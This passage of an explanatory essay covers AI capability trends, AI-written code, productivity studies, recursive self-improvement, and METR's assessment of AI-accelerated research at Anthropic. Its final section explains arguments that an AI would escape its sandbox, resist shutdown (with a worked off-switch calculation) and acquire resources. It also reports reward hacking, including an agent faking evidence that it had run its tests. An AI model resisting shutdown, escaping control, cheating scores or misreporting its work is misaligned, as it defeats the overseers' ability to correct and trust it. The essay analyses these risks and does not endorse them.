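where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. With b = 1 and a horizon of two hours, a model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

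The estimates have risen quickly. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gives two of them in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal reports its main figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon | Source |
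|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week | Faisal |

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of about 3.3 each year. Doubling every four months would be a factor of 8 each year. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, a factor of about 10 each year. Over two years, the three rates give growth of about 11, 64 and 100 times.

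The growth rate seems more reliable than any single time horizon. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks in the suite. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, people had done only 5 of its 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. The November update added much longer tasks.

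*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, also supports the trend. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

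Increasing task length by the same multiple does not always add the same difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of length adds equal difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the apparent speed of progress may come from models moving through the range where difficulty barely rises. That would not explain the growth since GPT-5, which was already well past that range.

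Models also sometimes cheat on the tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating they detected.

A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a programmer's job often involves incomplete requirements and undocumented decisions. METR warns that its human times are closer to what a new hire or freelance contractor would take than someone who knows the project. For the November update, it also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

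Figures from inside the companies are much lower. In November 2026, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) measured how the company's agents performed on its own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference*, the software that runs a finished model.

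Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with the METR trend at an 80% success rate. He puts the September frontier at 26.7 hours by the METR trend, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, therefore about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models lowers the ratio to 33, which is still large. A gap of that size would mean that on real work an agent may finish a three-hour task and then fail a fifteen-minute one.

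Naam extrapolated the 26.7-hour figure from a general index of benchmark scores; METR did not measure it. The 80% threshold also makes the comparison fragile, because if a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible or hopelessly described, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam acknowledges the objection about impossible tasks. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and it is safest to assume that a one-week horizon applies to well-specified work with a checkable result.

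### How much code AI writes

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or between June and September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He said that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code", but that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions.

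He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all code, the prediction failed badly. Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic in January 2026, months after the deadline. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers, which found that AI wrote 26.9% of production code between November 2025 and February 2026.

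The more generous reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. About seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing roughly 50% of the lines engineers merged into the company's shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Redwood, an AI safety research group, relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Redwood said the share might be closer to 90% if it included scripts that people run once and discard, though most people would not understand the prediction that way.

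That autumn, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it held "on many teams". In January, Fortune also called the prediction largely true at Anthropic, citing Claude Cowork, a product that Claude had written almost entirely. A single new product is weak evidence about a whole company's code, and Anthropic's own later figure fits Redwood's account better. Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of newly merged production code in June 2026, nine months after the deadline.

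Amodei was wrong about the date for his own company and much more wrong for the industry as a whole, but he was right that the share of code written by AI would rise very fast. Fortune puts that share at basically zero in early 2023. A forecaster in 2022 who expected it to reach 80% at a leading laboratory by mid-2026 would have sounded extreme.

Other laboratories report similar shares of AI-written code. WireByte's *AI tools claim high percentage of code generation* (2026) puts the share of OpenAI's merged production code at about 80% as well. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the result. Some individual engineers report higher shares. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying he submitted 22 sets of changes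 in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude.

Outside the laboratories, estimates of AI's share of new code depend on who is counting and what they count. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a JetBrains survey in which developers put the share at 47%. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals in which the average was 42% for 2025, but that included code that AI had only "significantly assisted". A programmer who accepts a suggestion and rewrites half of it might count it in one survey and leave it out of another.

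Public software projects allow a more direct count because some agents mark their work. In the week of 23 November 2026, Amplifying (2026) found Claude Code's marker on 16.9% of 1,990 recent *pull requests* (sets of changes submitted for approval). This figure covers only one product, and it is a minimum because some ways of merging code remove the marker. None of these broader measures is near 90%, more than a year after Amodei's deadline.

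In January 2026 Amodei made a bolder prediction, that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027. The prediction looks unlikely to come true by then, at least at OpenAI, given the company's failure rate on its inference code.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much work it saves. Redwood guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that hardly matters. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had raised the number of merged lines eightfold, but METR (2026) pointed out that more code is hard to translate into more research and development. If an engineer spends half the day coding and half on meetings, design and review, even instant coding would at most double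 the speed of the same kind of work. An eightfold rise in code therefore probably includes a lot that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

### Whether programmers get faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

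The developers' mistaken belief may matter more than the slowdown, which concerns tools from early 2025, because it gives a reason to distrust the many surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains. The slowdown is compatible with the time horizons, which compare a model with a skilled newcomer, because these developers already knew their projects well. An agent could match a newcomer on a task that takes the newcomer two hours and still slow down a developer who would have finished it in twenty minutes.

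METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new recruits, they took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

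For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves nothing on five and eight hours on each of the other five, so it saves 40 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

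Studying whole companies avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to agree to work without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, which adopted AI coding tools at different times. It compared changes in work at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not. Coding productivity rose more than the firms' software output. With agents, the delay moved to code review, where colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes.

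## AI that speeds up its own development

When a company uses an AI model to help build its next model, a better model now can mean an even better one sooner. This loop, in which each improvement speeds up the next, is called *recursive self-improvement*. Good predicted that the loop would accelerate until machines far exceeded people, an outcome called an *intelligence explosion*. Compilers and search engines have helped AI researchers for decades without causing an explosion, so for the prediction to come true, AI must do more than be useful in AI research.

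### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's version

Good argued in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the third follows from them. The fourth needs more support. If people could design the original machine, a better designer could probably improve on it, but that doesn't tell us how large the improvements would be or how long each would take. Imagine a machine that starts with an ability of 1. Its first redesign adds 0.5, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before:

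1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

This machine would go on improving forever without ever reaching twice its original ability.

Good's intelligence explosion also could not begin until somebody had built a machine that beat people at everything, and that machine's successors might need new hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture. Yudkowsky's seed AI only had to be good at programming and at designing AI. It would improve by rewriting its own source code, which it could test on the computer it already had.

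Yudkowsky assumed that an AI's intelligence would lie mostly in code it could read, but in a frontier model it lies mostly in the weights. A model can suggest changes to the comparatively short code that trains it, but finding out whether a change helps means training another network. A small test might take hours on a few chips, while a full-size model takes weeks or months on many thousands. Yudkowsky's self-improvement loop had no step that slow.

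### A simple growth model

Better researchers make progress faster, but they also use up the easy improvements faster. A simple growth model combines the two effects. Let S be the quality of AI software and E all the research effort that has gone into it so far. If S doubles r times for each doubling of E, then

S ∝ E^r

and one doubling of S takes a 2^(1/r)-fold increase in E. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Now assume that AI does all the research and that the hardware stays the same. Software that is twice as good then gets through twice as much research in a month. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows how each wait compares with the last:

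2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the formula gives these waiting times:

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | Accelerates |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Stays steady |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | Slows down |

If r is 2, any number of doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't literally happen, because software on fixed hardware must reach a limit, and r would fall as the software approached it. The gains before then could still be enormous. If r is 0.5, the fifth doubling would take 16 years. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which each doubling took half as long as the last, corresponds to an infinite r, meaning that improvements never get harder to find.

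The model leaves out a great deal, including the people who still do much of the research and the new chips that companies keep buying. But it does show that Good's fourth step, the explosion, requires r to stay above 1 for a while if hardware is fixed.

### Objections and replies

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave one of the best-known objections in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone brings limited gains. As evidence, he said that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom transform the world, and that a child who grows up without human company develops few of the abilities we associate with intelligence. He credited human achievement mostly to civilisation rather than to individuals, and said that no individual had ever designed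 anything smarter than themselves.

Surroundings matter, but so do brains, since a chimpanzee raised in a university town doesn't learn physics. AI models are also trained on much of what civilisation has written down. Chollet's point about individuals is a strong objection to the idea of a lone program rewriting itself, but a much weaker one when a company employs thousands of people and runs AI agents on many chips.

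Chollet also treated science as a system that already improves itself, because scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments. Yet he thought that science had advanced at a roughly steady pace while the resources devoted to it grew exponentially. His argument is a good warning against assuming that a feedback loop must cause runaway growth, but it is hard to quantify because whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, for example, the growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale and as an ever-steeper curve on a linear one.

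Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated a related question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority very quickly, because the AI would be improving its own ability to make improvements. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but gave people vastly more power. Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people, who copy, buy and build on each other's work, so one small team was unlikely to get ahead of the rest of the world.

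So far Hanson looks closer to the truth about who would be involved, because several large companies have built models of similar ability and the lead has passed between them. But his objection is mainly to the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind, so it is compatible with an explosion in which several companies took part. Hanson also thought that machines might one day make the whole economy grow far faster.

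In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That increase took about four decades, so research effort doubled roughly every ten years. Chip density doubled about every two years, or around five times for each doubling of effort, which is an r of about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but r was still far above 1, the threshold for an explosion in the growth model. Progress in chips did not explode because a denser chip does not do a chip designer's job. AI might do an AI researcher's job, but r for AI software could be quite different from r for transistors.

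### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers also need chips to find out which of their ideas work. If AI made them think ten times faster but they had no more chips, they would spend much of their time waiting for results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

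With the same chips, researchers who worked ten times faster would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and researchers who worked 100 times faster would make progress only about 13 times as fast. In practice, Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6. AI labour also uses chips, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users of coding agents among OpenAI's researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

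The usual reply is that good researchers learn more from each experiment and can often test an idea on a small model first. More efficient training methods also reduce the computing power needed for every later experiment. It is uncertain how much this helps, because some improvements hardly show up in small tests.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) addresses that difficulty. Forecasters commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing a given result takes) by the growth rate of research inputs. But a new method might reduce the computing needed by 10% in a small training run and by 75% in a very large one. Companies have kept making their training runs larger, so their past efficiency gains partly come from the increase in scale. If hardware were fixed, the gains would be smaller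 and r would be lower.

Davidson thinks the error is small if companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's, as he guesses they do. In his invented example, the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times in a year, and holding the size of the training run fixed gives 2.5. Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these numbers, so the correction lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 2 would fall to 1.5, which still implies an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, which is below the threshold for one. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to determine the size of the error.

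Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than larger training runs to the growth of model abilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had generally estimated. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if researchers need a great many experiments to find the algorithms that reduce the computation a training run needs. Most of the progress can then come from software while chips remain as much of a limit as before.

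### Two small demonstrations

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, used Gemini models to make the training of Gemini models slightly faster. The models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the system makes further changes to the best ones. Google DeepMind used it to speed up a calculation used throughout Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. A company would need many such gains, and would have to keep finding them, to produce anything like an intelligence explosion.

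The same month, researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which comes closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a program that edits itself. This coding agent rewrites its own code and is then scored on a programming test. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including mediocre ones that may lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the agent's score on a benchmark of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%.

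The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design in which a program changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for almost all real software, so the Darwin version relies on tests. It rewrote only the tools, instructions and procedures around a language model whose weights stayed fixed. Changing these can make better use of the model's abilities, but the gains should eventually stop unless somebody also trains a better model. In some runs, the agent faked evidence that it had run its tests. Reward hacking is a particular danger in this kind of system because an agent that gets a high score by cheating passes that behavior on to its successors.

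### How to tell whether progress has sped up

Neither system shows that AI development as a whole is going faster. Measuring that requires a scale that covers both a weak model from 2023 and a strong one from 2026, but almost any single benchmark is too hard for the first or too easy for the second. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the number of benchmarks at 37.

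The index uses a statistical method from school testing called *item response theory*. A computer gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and adjusts them all until they fit the known results as well as possible. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%. Not every model has to take every test. If model A did slightly better than B on one benchmark, and B did slightly better than C on another, the method can place all three.

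Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. To look for a speed-up, analysts fit two straight lines, joined at a break, to the scores over time and divide the second slope by the first. If scores rose 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.9.

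A ratio of 2 does not strictly mean that research happens twice as fast, because the points come from benchmark results and have no natural unit. Another equally sensible scale could give a different ratio.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of whether AI is speeding up AI research and development. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

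METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though according to Bot Mutiny it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the result depends on analysts' choices in a way the confidence interval does not capture.

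When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or that other developers may do more than Anthropic to tune their models for benchmarks. The first explanation would weaken the main finding, but the second would leave it mostly intact.

The 1.9 figure also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. He also found it odd that METR's staff were surprised, and noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

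Measuring a speed-up is easier than finding its cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without that help would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before:

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team disagreed on some points, and that METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress.

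Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a list of what speeds up research would help competitors, but the public still has to take it largely on trust that AI caused the faster progress. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for concluding too much from a small staff survey and for counting one missing answer as a no.

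Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In August, the company's public risk report described a large speed-up in research from AI, but less than a doubling. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

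The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing AI research rather than extra computing power. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches the milder conclusion that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

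### Other explanations for the speed-up

After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist gave a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models also sped up by a factor of about two in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has taught to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI agents, which were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so their speed-up in late 2025 might be due to the same advance arriving later.

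This explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. It would also help explain why the speed-up looks smaller when METR adds other developers' models, and it agrees with METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. It explains the whole of 2026 less well, unless METR misread the evidence that Anthropic removed. If Anthropic's progress sped up because reasoning training arrived late, it should settle at its new rate, but if AI's help is the main cause, it should keep getting faster as the models improve.

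Data from OpenAI also point to something beyond reasoning training. A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models comes later, so it doesn't affect this figure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

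The change is striking, but OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code. A model can get better at predicting code because its developers trained it on more code or used a larger training run, so a faster fall in loss is weak evidence about whether people or AI came up with the improvements.

### From a doubling to an explosion

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment and saw only the public version, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. That progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from larger training runs. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of it, and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

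She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. With the same chips, progress would grow only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of these numbers, or between 4 and 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about 10. This is more extreme than it may sound, because it is equivalent to researchers doing everything ten times faster, including meetings and thinking.

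Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. But programmers have greatly misjudged such gains before. In a METR (2026) survey of engineers and researchers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while the median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely in the spring of 2026.

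Kwa worked in the other direction, from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula makes them

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa lowers his estimate of researchers' productivity to about 2.5 times, to allow for padded or barely useful code. By his method, doubling the speed of research would take researchers who were 3.5 times as productive, not 10. Most of the gap comes from Cotra's separate allowances for larger training runs and for ideas getting harder to find. If algorithms have supplied most of the past progress, as Kaplan suggests, her figure should come down somewhat. With algorithms at 80%, they would need to improve 2.25 times as fast, and labour would need to speed up about fivefold before any allowance for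 harder ideas.

Cotra's most dramatic claim is that if AI has already doubled the rate of progress, better AI should raise it further, and a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. In terms of the growth model, this means that r is above 1 and will stay there. But she acknowledges that the extrapolation could fail, because labour has to keep speeding up just to hold progress at its new rate. One change of slope at one company can't show whether AI will supply that extra labour fast enough. A further speed-up, without faster growth in computing power, would be much better evidence.

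The extrapolation is also sound only if better benchmark scores mean better research. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably finish grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. His data hardly cover Anthropic, which has published less, so they do not refute METR's finding about that company.

### A company in the loop

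The loop that METR studied differs from the one Yudkowsky described because the AI model helps a large organisation produce a different model instead of editing itself. An agent suggests an experiment or writes the code for it. Researchers decide which ideas get chips to run on, and the agent may then run the tests and analyse the results. People choose which changes go into the next large training run. Months later the company has a new model, its staff begin to use it, and the cycle starts again.

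AI's part in the cycle is growing. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time when checking on training runs. Chan and Huamani write that, as METR understood it, AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers there described "signs of life".

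Good expected a machine to surpass people at everything before it sped up machine design, but the speed-up began with models that still needed people to direct them. Yudkowsky was right that programming skill would be enough to start the process, although he expected the program to work on itself.

A company's loop is slower than a program's, and it gives people chances to intervene, such as by refusing to approve a training run or limiting the chips that agents may use. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which includes much of its skill at writing code. A limit based on loss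 alone could therefore miss some of the abilities that speed up AI research most.

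## Why an AI system was expected to leave its test environment

People can control a model only if they can run it, test it and stop it. People who predict escape expect this control to fail, perhaps during testing. To leave its sandbox, a system needs both a reason and a means, and the early writers argued for each separately. The reason can simply be that getting out would help the system reach its goal or raise its score, and it need not involve feelings.

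### Goals that lead to other goals

The best-known argument for why an AI system would leave its test environment comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that even an AI system with a harmless goal would behave harmfully unless its designers took great care. He called the harmful tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

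The main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot could not play if it were switched off, so it would try to prevent that. Extra computing power would improve its play, so it would try to take resources, break into other machines and copy itself. Its programmers would not have asked for any of this. The robot would treat any barriers they put in its way as further problems to solve.

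A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the robot expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. If it does nothing, it can expect

0.9 × 100 = 90 wins

If disabling the switch would use up time worth two games, the robot can expect 98 wins. A robot that always picks the action with the most expected wins will therefore disable the switch whenever doing so uses up time worth less than ten games. By the same calculation, the robot has no reason to touch the switch if its goal covers only the current game, if it has no information that the switch exists, or if resisting would probably fail and lose it more than ten games.

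Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these help with a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Even an agent whose goal was to make just 32 paperclips might use more and more resources to check that it really had made 32.

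Bostrom qualified this argument. An agent with no easy way to get resources may not find them worth the effort, and competitors may already hold them. Software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. He also disliked the word "drive", pointing out that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, even though doing so helps most of them carry out their plans.

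Many listeners rejected the argument outright. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled people standing up red in the face at his lectures, although he thought the logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew. Philosophers have raised more specific objections. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, notes that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. An action that raises the chance of success by one in a billion promotes the goal in some sense, but it may not be worth the effort. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines four possible weaknesses, one of which is that human motives are messy. People pursue several goals at once and often abandon them halfway, and a model that learned from human writing might do the same.

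The argument is therefore strongest for a single-minded agent with an open-ended goal, and it is unclear how closely any frontier model fits that description.

### Reward hacking

A system could also leave its sandbox without having a long-term goal, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the score, including reward hacking.

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists similar cases from those years, including a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball to make a human judge think it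 had grabbed the ball.

Omohundro had described the same problem in 2008. In his example, a chess robot keeps an internal count of its wins, and if its goal is to maximize that count, it can increase the number without playing. He proposed defining the goal by what should happen in the world, but that is hard to apply to a model trained by automatic scoring, because the training program has only the score.

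Training can strengthen cheating more as tasks get harder. One training rule, for example, compares each attempt's reward with the average of eight attempts. If one attempt passes honestly, one passes by cheating and six fail, the average is 0.25 and both passes earn +0.75, so training strengthens honest work and cheating equally. If only the cheating attempt passes on a harder problem, it earns +0.875 and training does not strengthen honest work at all.

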